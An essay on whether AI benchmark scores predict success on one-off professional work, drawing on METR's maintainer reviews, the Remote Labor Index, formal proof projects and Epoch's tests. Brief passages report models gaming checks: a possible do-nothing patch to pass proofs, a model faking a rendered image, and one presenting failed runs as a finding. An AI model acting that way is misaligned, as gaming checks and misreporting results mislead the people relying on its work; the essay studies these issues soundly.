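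Organisations have long passed unusual work up to someone who knows more. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, saying in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In their model, each project involves a problem with a difficulty between 0 and 1, and a worker solves it if their knowledge is at least that high. Otherwise the worker asks a more knowledgeable "solver", which takes up some of the solver's time. AI enters the model as a worker with a given level of knowledge. At a level of 0.8 it handles 80% of projects alone, and if each question took half the time a worker spends on a project, one human solver could deal with the exceptions from ten such workers.

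This arrangement depends on the worker knowing when it is stuck. A system with no information about the founder's attachment to the original plant would not get stuck. It would close the plant because doing so makes financial sense, and the finance director would see nothing in the plan that suggested checking for this problem.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly that AI can do more than people can depend on it to do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods, such as a new language model, from progress in applications, the products people build with those methods. Benchmarks measure the methods, and a better method does not by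 itself make a product dependable.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare chess with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took more than two decades because mistakes on a road are dangerous and engineers could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting lag the "capability-reliability gap" and say it has been a major barrier to useful agents, even for simple tasks such as booking travel.

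Driving, booking travel and customer service are all repeated tasks, so the gap also exists in repeated work. The essay's argument about organisations is more relevant to one-off work. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so the learning loop may have to run separately in each industry and, for complex tasks, in each firm. Privacy rules and reluctance to share data make it harder to pool what different firms learn. A bespoke project is the extreme case, because the loop would have to run on a job that happens once.

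Law is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of how benchmarks mislead. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the US bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards remembering and applying legal knowledge. As Narayanan put it in slides for a World Bank conference, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." Sorting legal requests by area of law is easier to evaluate than drafting a court filing, which has no clear right answer because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, in general, the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles professional work.

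If the rule holds, scores on checkable tasks will systematically overstate how well AI does one-off work. But the essay supports the rule with examples, not measurements, and the rule leaves open whether models with better scores also do better professional work. Zhu found that models' other benchmark results largely predict how they rank on GDPval, which suggests that they often do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building the application and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. They say such studies generally found modest benefits, with AI helping professionals more often than replacing them.

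Their view is compatible with models continuing to improve. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they noted a surge of interest after GPT-5 disappointed some people in 2025, and warned that anyone won over by the disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. They also worked with Rabanser and colleagues on measuring agents' reliability separately from accuracy, which the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes as a way to make up for lags in reliability. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they still see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

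### The boundary has moved before

The obvious reply is that people have set this boundary too low before. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, software reads handwriting, and language models handle idioms and write persuasive arguments. Autor and colleagues had hedged by writing "at present" and "(yet)", but machines crossed the boundary they described within about two decades, because engineers stopped trying to write the rules and gave machines examples. Anyone who now says that AI cannot learn judgement because nobody can specify it is repeating an argument that has already failed.

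The automation of city driving and cheque reading is weaker evidence than it looks that AI will master one-off work. Both tasks were nonroutine, but people did them constantly, which gave engineers a great many examples. Automating them showed that machines can do a task without explicit rules, but not whether they can do one that is rarely repeated.

Translation is a better test, because a translator's text is usually new, made for one client, and unlikely to recur. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor concede that language models have made translation applications relatively trivial to develop, and that translators and copywriters have suffered substantial job losses. Although each translation is a one-off, the craft is much the same from one client to the next, and the source text contains most of what the translator needs to know. Where both conditions hold, the argument from missing examples has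 little force.

The restructuring plan meets the first condition better than the second. The finance director could supply some of the missing context by handing over board minutes, loan agreements and years of email, but these may not mention the founder's attachment to the original plant. A human adviser from outside the company would also lack this information, and would be expected to ask the board which options are off the table. Missing context is therefore a lasting obstacle for AI only if AI systems are worse than outside advisers at asking such questions, or if people are less willing to answer an AI's questions.

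Benchmarks that give the system a fixed brief cannot test either claim. A fairer comparison would give an AI system and a human adviser the same documents and the same number of hours with the board, then have the lenders judge both plans. If the system still missed the founder's objection more often, the doubters would have found a weakness that better models and fuller files do not fix. If it did as well as the adviser, much of the difficulty they attribute to one-off work would come from how clients brief AI.

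## The case that checking matters more than repetition

A third view holds that AI does well on work that people can check quickly, even if it comes up only once, and badly on work that nobody can check, even if people do it every day. On this view, a one-off move of customer records to a new database should go well because a short program can compare the old and new records. The chief executive's weekly message to staff may stay mediocre for years because nobody can score it.

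People who hold this view are as wary of benchmark averages as the doubters are, because most benchmark tasks can be checked. But they expect AI to do a lot of work that has no precedent.

### Why training favours work a machine can score

The view rests largely on how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the model is adjusted to make attempts like the best ones more likely. For example, a model writes 20 solutions to a programming problem, and a program tests each one. If four pass, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make those four more likely and the other 16 less likely, then moves on to another problem.

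Every attempt needs a score, so the time scoring takes limits how much a model can practise. If a test takes ten seconds, scoring 100,000 attempts takes about 280 hours of computer time, which 30 machines can finish overnight. If an expert needs an hour to judge each attempt, scoring them all would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. For restructuring plans, even an expert's score would be a guess, because the lenders take months to respond.

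The problems a model practises on don't have to repeat. It can work through 100,000 different programming problems and get better at writing programs that pass tests, including programs that only one client will ever need. On the third view, models should therefore succeed on rare jobs, provided that a machine can score similar jobs.

A checker also helps after training, because the system can keep trying until an answer passes. For this reason, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers formal proofs one of the best uses of language models. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a small program, the proof checker, can confirm every step. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Suppose a system gets a job right on 30% of attempts. With a checker and ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once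 about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). Without a checker, a client who can't tell the ten drafts apart will pick a correct one only 30% of the time. Real attempts by one model often share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Economists have long sorted tasks into routine and nonroutine. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the line that now matters runs between tasks people can measure and tasks they can't. In their model, every task has two costs. Slightly simplified, the first is

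cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

H is the task's "information entropy", which stands for how many things somebody would have to measure to settle what the right result is. It is low for an invoice and high for a business strategy. K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is proprietary knowledge, such as a firm's own records. If computing power doubles, the cost of automating every task halves. The second formula is

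cost to verify = w × t / S

Here t is the delay before the outcome shows whether the work was right, S is the checker's experience, and w is what the checker's time is worth. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reports an error within milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment may take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even if reading the proposal took one afternoon, because the checker is responsible for the result until the outcome is known. With the same checker, a job whose outcome takes two years to appear costs about 100 times as much to verify as one whose outcome takes a week.

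Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can foresee how a job will turn out. But experts charge more, and an adviser with twice the experience who charges three times as much makes the check 50% more expensive.

Computing power appears only in the formula for the cost to automate, so that cost keeps falling, while the cost to verify depends on human time. Neither formula includes how often a task comes up. A firm will automate a task if the cost to automate is below w, the human wage, and it can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is below B, the most it would pay for checking. These two thresholds divide tasks into four regions.

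| Region | Cheaper to use | Can the firm afford to check? | A job that seems to belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | AI | Yes | Coding an invoice, or a software patch with thorough tests |
| Runaway Risk Zone | AI | No | A patch to billing code that no test covers |
| Human Artisan Zone | A person | Yes | A theorem that models cannot yet prove |
| Pure Tacit Zone | A person | No | A company strategy |

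Catalini and colleagues give strategy as an example of high entropy. The other jobs are not in their paper, and some could belong in more than one region. A patch is safe if the tests cover everything it affects, but a mistake in an untested billing rule may surface a year later. Theorems used to belong mostly in the Human Artisan Zone, since a mathematician might need years to find a proof that a colleague could check in weeks. Now that AI has solved famous open problems, many theorems have moved to the Safe Industrial Zone.

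Company strategy is the hardest to place. It belongs in the Pure Tacit Zone because a good strategy depends on knowledge of customers, rivals and the board's wishes that nobody has fully recorded. But a model can already write a plausible strategy in minutes, and if a board accepts one it can't judge, the task moves into the Runaway Risk Zone.

In the model, falling automation costs can move a one-off task from the Pure Tacit Zone to the Runaway Risk Zone without making it any easier to check. The finance director's plan would cost less to produce every year, but she would still wait months for the lenders' answer.

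The early adoption of AI fits the model. The first widely used systems produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. But AI also learned to do these tasks early, so the pattern doesn't show that ease of checking caused their adoption. The model is also theoretical. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and H is a proxy that nobody can measure directly from a real task.

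### The "growing chasm"

There is less evidence than theory on how far open-ended work lags. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Writing about AI that automates AI research, they point out that most tests of this ability use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI has improved rapidly on those. Their own project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy tasks instead. When frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

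The rejections show that the agents fell short of a high standard, on one kind of work, at one time. To show that the gap is growing, Kapoor and colleagues would need to run the same test on successive models, and they plan to repeat it regularly. In a note on Substack, Narayanan accepts that AI may soon overcome the weaknesses in creativity and judgement that the research test exposed. He expects people to hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. In the manufacturer's case, AI would build the cash forecast, and the finance director would work out which questions it has to answer.

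When Epoch tested models on its own work, they did better on clearly defined tasks, which supports the view that models are more reliable when their work can be checked. The MIT study complicates this view, because workers found most of the models' answers usable even though many of the tasks had no single right answer. Long tasks can also be hard even when they are checkable, since success fell faster with length on METR's checkable tasks than on the MIT study's tasks.

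### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Some one-off work can be checked if someone first writes down exactly what counts as correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many programs reuse. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort. The seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify.

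Before Claude could start, each library needed a definition of correct behaviour. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project took these definitions from the libraries' existing tests. Programmers often test software by "fuzzing" it, which means feeding it random input until it crashes. A short program called a fuzz harness passes each input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned each harness into a theorem.

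1. They compiled the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, and added checks that turn silent memory errors into crashes.
2. They combined this program with Theorem's mathematical descriptions of the chip and of the Linux operating system.
3. From these, software generated a theorem stating that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
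4. Claude wrote a proof, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected it.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, and the software generated a new theorem for the patched version. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, and the total was 180 million (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). People hardly need to read any of these lines, because the checker has confirmed every step.

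Each of these proofs is a one-off, since nobody needs to prove the same version of a library twice. But all the theorems have the same form, so the project could use one procedure on all 123 libraries.

A proof checker does not test whether a theorem captures what people want. Claude could have passed the check by patching a library to do nothing, so that it never crashed. The designers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited a log of every change.

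A valid proof can also miss a bug. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which a library reads a file in chunks. Its harness opens a file, reads one chunk and closes the file, and one can prove that this never crashes. However, the library limits each chunk to the length of the whole file instead of the length still unread, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file will run 16 bytes past the end. The proof misses this bug because the theorem covers only a single read.

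Lim and colleagues therefore wrote harnesses that allow any legal sequence of calls to each of 29 libraries, although theorems about these harnesses are harder to prove. They think the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach the same conclusion at the verification company Runtime Verification. Even in code, people leave much of what they want unstated. Logic bugs occur when software breaks these unstated rules, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

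The definition of "right" is easiest to supply when it already exists in another form. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating code from Rocq to Lean, another proof checker. The tool reads the original code, generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, and checks a model's attempts against it. The manufacturer's database move works similarly, because the old records determine what the new ones should contain.

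A program could also check parts of the restructuring plan, such as whether the cash forecast adds up, whether every loan appears and whether the company always meets its lenders' conditions. It would still pass a plan to sell the founder's original plant unless somebody had written down that the plant was not for sale.

### Repetition supplies known answers

Checking and repetition are harder to separate than they seem in the third view, because repetition is one of the main things that make work checkable. The clerk can check the system's invoices because the firm has coded thousands before and settled how to treat each kind. The firm can also test any new system overnight on those old invoices.

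Frequency therefore affects both of Catalini's formulas indirectly. Doing a task often adds to a firm's records, which raises P, and gives its staff experience, which raises S. In the model, experience grows with the time people spend doing or practising the work, and fades otherwise. So Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI does all the simple work and junior staff never gain the experience they would need to check the difficult work.

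If AI does better on common tasks than on rare ones, the reason may be that common tasks more often have answers that can be checked. Testing this requires tasks that are rare but easy to check, or common but hard to check. The library proofs are rare and checkable, and they went well. Epoch's charts recur but are hard to score, and a model did poorly on one. Both cases favour the view that checking matters more than repetition, but there are few such cases.

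The available evidence is also biased toward checkable work, because people can count how often AI succeeds at it. They know little about how often AI succeeds or fails at work that is hard to check. Some of the apparent gap between the two kinds of work may reflect stricter scoring in some studies than in others.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Developers can also train models on work with no right answer. For years they have shown people pairs of chatbot replies, trained a second model to predict which reply people prefer, and used its predictions as scores. A rubric makes the score more specific. An expert lists what a good answer should contain, and an AI judge checks each answer for every item. For a restructuring plan, the list might include a forecast that never runs out of cash, an offer to every lender and a reason for choosing one plant over another. The judge can then score thousands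 of attempts at little cost.

If rubrics work well, they would give open-ended work much of the training advantage that code and mathematics have had. The main danger is that a model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing the work well. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge scored newer models far too generously, and training against a judge like that would reward bad work that it mistook for good. A rubric also leaves out anything its writer didn't think of, such as the founder's wishes.

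Catalini and colleagues expect AI judges to share the blind spots of the systems they judge. In their model, a firm that uses AI to check AI appears to verify more of its work while the work drifts further from what people want. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini calls the result a false sense of confidence. The size of the problem depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes, and Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared errors without estimating it.

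Rubrics also expose a weakness in the third view, which is that the tasks that count as "checkable" can change. Catalini and colleagues count a check as ordinary automated work once a metric can do it, as when code passes a test. If rubric training made AI good at restructuring plans, a defender could say that the plans had become measurable, and no result would count against the view. A fair test would fix the labels before any model attempts the jobs. Researchers could have experts estimate the cost of checking each of several hundred jobs, take each job's frequency from O\*NET, and see which of the two better predicts where the models succeed.

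## How far test scores hold up on real projects

Researchers seldom compare a model's test scores with the judgment of people who would have to use its work, because these judgments are slow and expensive to collect. The best comparisons cover open-source code, freelance projects and the everyday work of one research organisation. In all of them, people accepted much less of the AI's work than the scores suggested. Custom briefs explain less of this gap than one might expect.

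### Code that passes its tests

Code allows the most direct comparison because automated tests and a human reviewer can check the same patch (a set of changes to the code). SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an agent receives the code as it stood before a developer fixed the problem and writes its own patch, which an automated grader checks with the original developer's tests. Each problem is a one-off job, since nobody needs to fix the same bug twice, but fixing bugs is a very common kind of work.

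In March 2026 METR published a study of whether the projects would have accepted such patches. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. METR collected attempts at those 95 problems by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, including all 265 that had passed the tests, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

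To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their official code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, though on average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to acceptable. Since all of these patches had passed review before, some rejections of AI work must also be due to the reviewer.

The models passed the tests on 56% of their attempts, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. To allow for strict reviewing, METR divides the models' merge rate by 68%, the share of human patches that the maintainers would have merged. The adjusted rate is a little over 30%, which is 24 points below the test pass rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

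Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, and the tests had not caught this. Others worked, but the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix changed from model to model in ways that test scores did not reflect. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of attempts that passed the tests rose from 54% to 63%, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more patches. Opus 4 solved more of the problems, but often in code that the maintainers did not want to keep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 66% and improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed 64%, about the same as the two newer Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

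The gap also seemed to widen, since the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. But when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap but very little evidence for the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

METR favoured the models by deleting stray debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would have received the maintainer's comments and revised the patch. For this reason, METR does not conclude that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable code. The models are also more than a year old now.

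METR had found an even wider gap in its *Research Update* of August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. The problems had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR's staff then examined 15 of the model's patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting errors.

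The staff, who were not the projects' maintainers, roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. A rejected patch can therefore still save time, but only if someone notices what is missing.

METR suspects that training partly explains these failures, because developers often reward models for passing automatic checks, and few such checks can measure whether documentation is clear. That would support the view that AI does best where work is easy to check. Missing context probably did not cause the failures, because the two projects hold all their discussions in public and document their standards well, and METR judged that the problems could be solved without private knowledge.

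But METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults, which would help repeated work more than one-off work. A project that merges hundreds of patches a year can notice that its agent forgets the documentation, add a line to the instructions and benefit from it on every later patch. A client with one job has to anticipate such faults in the first briefing.

### Freelance projects

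The Remote Labor Index (RLI) goes further towards one-off work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it by buying past projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and adding some from elsewhere. Each project included the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered. From the 550 projects that freelancers offered, plus the additions, they selected 240. The median working time was 11.5 hours, but a few projects took more than 100 hours, which raised the average to 29. Half of the projects cost $200 or less.

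The RLI leaves out jobs that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring; jobs that need a team, such as managing a project; and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The finance director's restructuring plan would be excluded on all three grounds. The RLI's projects are custom work, but one person can finish each of them alone from a written brief.

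Three people compared each piece of AI work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers had first tried a checklist for each project, but found that work could meet the items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Developers who hope to train models on open-ended work with rubrics may face the same problem.

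The judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, partly because they could compare the AI's work with a finished professional version. A real client has no such version, so checking the same work would take longer or catch fewer problems. However, a real client might accept work slightly worse than a freelancer's if it cost far less, and the judges' standard did not account for price.

According to Mazeika and colleagues, the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Because almost every project failed, chance alone could produce similar agreement. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Many failures were too obvious to dispute, though. One video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and some drawings consisted of basic shapes, like a child's. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work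 improves and its faults become harder to find.

In the first tests, in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap jobs, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set. Mazeika and colleagues also classified the faults that judges found in about 400 pieces of AI work. A piece could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of AI work affected |
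|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work, such as missing parts or cut-off videos | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set a later record of 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. Better scaffolds explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. According to Brand and Burnham, the testers had already installed more software and lengthened the time limit when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. The Center for AI Safety then ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the same scaffold, and they scored 8.3% and 15.8%. It capped spending per project at $50 for Opus and $150 for Fable, whose output costs more, and chose these limits so that models would seldom reach them. The newer model is therefore the most likely reason the score nearly doubled.

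The Center for AI Safety says that its second agent, which criticises drafts, improved the results, but does not report by how much. Running an older model such as Opus 4.6, which scored 4.2%, in the new scaffold would show how much the scaffold contributed.

Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so its result of 15.8% probably understates what AI can do now. Outsiders cannot examine most of the projects, because the researchers keep 230 of the 240 private to stop developers from training on them. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info" in its benchmark catalogue instead of rating its quality.

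### Why the same generation of models scored 74% and 4%

The best score on APEX-Agents in February 2026 was 30%, between the RLI's 4% and GDPval's 74%. The tasks in these benchmarks do not support the conclusion that AI can do standard office work but fails when a real client wants something particular.

GDPval's briefs are also specific. In two of Brand and Burnham's examples, an account manager must prepare one medical customer a quote that meets certain World Health Organization standards, and a supervisor at a private investigation firm must combine two field investigators' reports on an insurance claim. These jobs are no more likely to recur in the same form than the RLI project for 3D animations of a pair of earbuds. If custom briefs were the main obstacle, GDPval scores should have been low too.

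The benchmarks differ most clearly in what the model has to produce. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing in ordinary office files, and about 90% of the answers in APEX-Agents are plain text. The RLI is limited to projects that a judge could assess by looking or listening, so most of them involve images, video, sound or 3D models. A model could fail the earbud project because it can't animate the earbuds, even if it understood exactly what the client wanted.

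The tools made this worse. In one of the two early scaffolds, the models worked on a Linux desktop and had to use less capable substitutes for Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which do not run on Linux. In the other, they worked through typed commands and relied on separate AI systems for images, voices and video. The video generator often garbled written text, and the errors carried over into the work the models delivered.

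The successes on the RLI fit this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that AI matched the freelancers mostly on audio editing, images such as logos and advertisements, written reports and code for interactive charts. These were all custom jobs, but models could produce the required output directly or with a simple tool.

Task length cannot explain the order of the three benchmarks, because people needed less time for APEX-Agents tasks than for GDPval tasks, yet models did much worse on APEX-Agents. One likely cause of its low scores is that the designers used language models to make the tasks harder, so the scores partly reflect how hard they chose to make them. Another is that the agent had to sort through irrelevant files and manage 79 separate tools, many of them little more than wrappers for programs that models could already use. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would have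 done better with a plain coding agent.

GDPval scores may also overstate how well models would do on real commissions, because the benchmark's tasks are tidier. About 5% of the tasks were written about future events that have since happened. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier once the figures are on the web.

Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes. One way to find out would be to collect past freelance projects that produced a document or spreadsheet, have models attempt them, and judge the results as the RLI does. If models did nearly as well as on GDPval, the media formats would account for most of the gap. Results nearly as bad as on the RLI would mean that real commissions are harder in some way than tasks experts invent. Until someone does this, the 4% is poor evidence that AI cannot handle custom briefs, and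 the 74% is poor evidence that it can handle whole professional projects.

Brand and Burnham expect high scores on these benchmarks to lead people to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. They do not expect high scores to mean that AI can do entire jobs, because none of the three benchmarks lets the system ask the client a question.

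### Long projects and an automated judge

Success on the RLI did not fall with project length, which conflicts with the assumption behind METR's time horizons that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety points out that current models still can't do some work a professional does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recorded song or trying out a real-time game. But the models can finish some digital art and coding jobs in minutes, when a person would need hours.

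The RLI result goes further than the MIT study, which found a slow decline with length. It is plausible because, as Brand and Burnham point out, RLI projects involve many fiddly details, and a program that can draw one frame of an animation can often draw a thousand with little extra work. But GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 only 20, spread across several groups of project lengths, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

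A client cannot judge the risk of giving a job to AI by how many hours it would take a person. A two-hour task that depends on watching a game being played may suit AI less than a week of drafting. Length is a better guide in software, where METR measured its time horizons.

The Center for AI Safety's automated judge opens both versions of a project in the relevant software and inspects them as a client might. The researchers tuned it by adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about as much work by four older models as people had (3.3% overall), but it then accepted far too much work by newer models.

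The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to weaknesses that the judge shares with the systems it judges. Discovering that GPT-5.5 had faked its picture of the redesigned bathroom requires opening the 3D model, and a judge that cannot operate the 3D software reliably will probably accept the picture. Older models seldom produced work that looked good on the surface, so a threshold that suited them was too lenient for newer models.

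The judge's ranking matched the human one more closely, with a correlation of 0.90. But it rated the two newer models almost equally, whereas people had accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval has a milder version of this problem. It agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

The same thing could happen to a firm that uses AI to check AI. Suppose it tests an automated checker against its own staff, finds that they agree, and then upgrades the model that does the work. The test is weak evidence about the new model, whose mistakes may be harder to find. The clerk checking invoices can draw a new sample of 400 the same week and discover the problem, but the firm has no new sample to draw for work that comes up once.

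### Epoch's own work

In an October 2026 test, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Epoch AI, each model received about as much context as a new employee would. Each had its own workspace and Google account, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

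This is more context than benchmarks usually provide, and the tasks are closer to ordinary employment than to freelancing. They also mix repeated and one-off work, because Epoch publishes research reports regularly but each one has to contain something new.

The leading models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have earned those points on the easier checklist items, so the score could represent much less than 65% of the difficulty. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

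In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A checklist would credit much of this work because the experiment ran and the write-up existed, but the conclusion was wrong, and anyone who read only the write-up could have believed it.

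Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had removed one such task from the test, a basic chart that it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, no model will ever meet the standard on the tasks that remain, however much of the organisation's work AI has taken over. Putting the chart task back with a score of 100% would raise the leaders' average only from 65% to 68%, but it would raise the share of tasks on which they meet the standard from none to one in twelve. That share is more useful than the average to a firm deciding what to automate.

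In the November test, Hong again found that no model met the employee standard, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on whether Epoch would otherwise have hired an employee or a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that has to decide when its work is finished.

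Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, where Fable has a record score of 174. In the November test on Epoch's own work, however, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. If that test was about as small as October's, luck could explain some of the gap, but the gap is too large to ignore when choosing a system for this kind of work.

The models rank in the opposite order on another set of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks that 14 specialist firms helped make, in fields such as chip design, law and trading. They ranked Astra first, although they found it weak at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and so left out others, such as government and property. Both results can be right, because Epoch's work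 is largely charts, data and research writing, while a bank or a chip designer needs other kinds of work.

Epoch's evidence is limited because it comes from a single organisation with high standards and an unusual subject, and because the models could not ask a colleague for advice or respond to an editor's comments, as a new employee would. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task he set it, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. The chart task suggests that AI will become able to do these tasks one by one.

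### Ranking, level and the single job

Evidence from finished work supports three uses of test scores to very different degrees: ranking systems, predicting success rates and predicting the result of a single job.

Test scores help buyers choose between systems when the systems are far apart. Newer models generally did better than older ones on the RLI, as well as on ordinary benchmarks, and a firm that replaced a 2024 model with a current one could expect better work on almost any kind of job. Scores were a poor guide to the leading models, which most buyers compare. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were two points apart on the tests, but maintainers found very different code quality. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied on an index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's work. A buyer would learn more from trying both systems on a few samples of its own work than from a small difference on a leaderboard.

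Success rates carried over much less well. Test scores would still be useful for planning if the error were constant, for instance if people always accepted about half of the work that passes a test. The table compares each automated score with human judgments of the same kind of work.

| Work | Automated score | Accepted by people | Accepted share as a fraction of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 coding problems, five models | 56% | 21% | 0.4 |
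| The same, allowing for strict reviewers | 56% | 32% | 0.6 |
| 18 coding problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0% | 0 |
| RLI projects, four older models | 3% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
| RLI projects, GPT-5.5 | 17.9% | 6.25% | 0.3 |
| RLI projects, Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8% | 8.33% | 0.4 |

The fraction ranges from 0 to 1.1, and the highest value comes from the models the researchers had used to tune the judge. The automated scores were usually too high, by an amount that depended on the reviewers, the kind of work and the age of the model. A manager who halved a published score would do better than one who took it at face value, but could still hire far too few or far too many reviewers.

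Scores can also be too low. The early RLI runs used older models with unsuitable software, and many clients would accept work slightly worse than a freelancer's if it were cheaper. In METR's August study, patches that nobody would have merged still contained about two thirds of the work. A system with a very low automation rate may therefore still be useful for first drafts, if fixing a draft takes less time than starting over.

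These studies don't show how well anyone can predict a model's result on a single job, because none of them had anyone make a prediction for each job before the model attempted it. They do offer some clues, which concern the job more than the system. Models did better when the result was text, code or data than when it was an animation or a 3D model, and better when the brief defined success. On freelance projects, the number of hours a person would need had almost no relationship to how well the models did.

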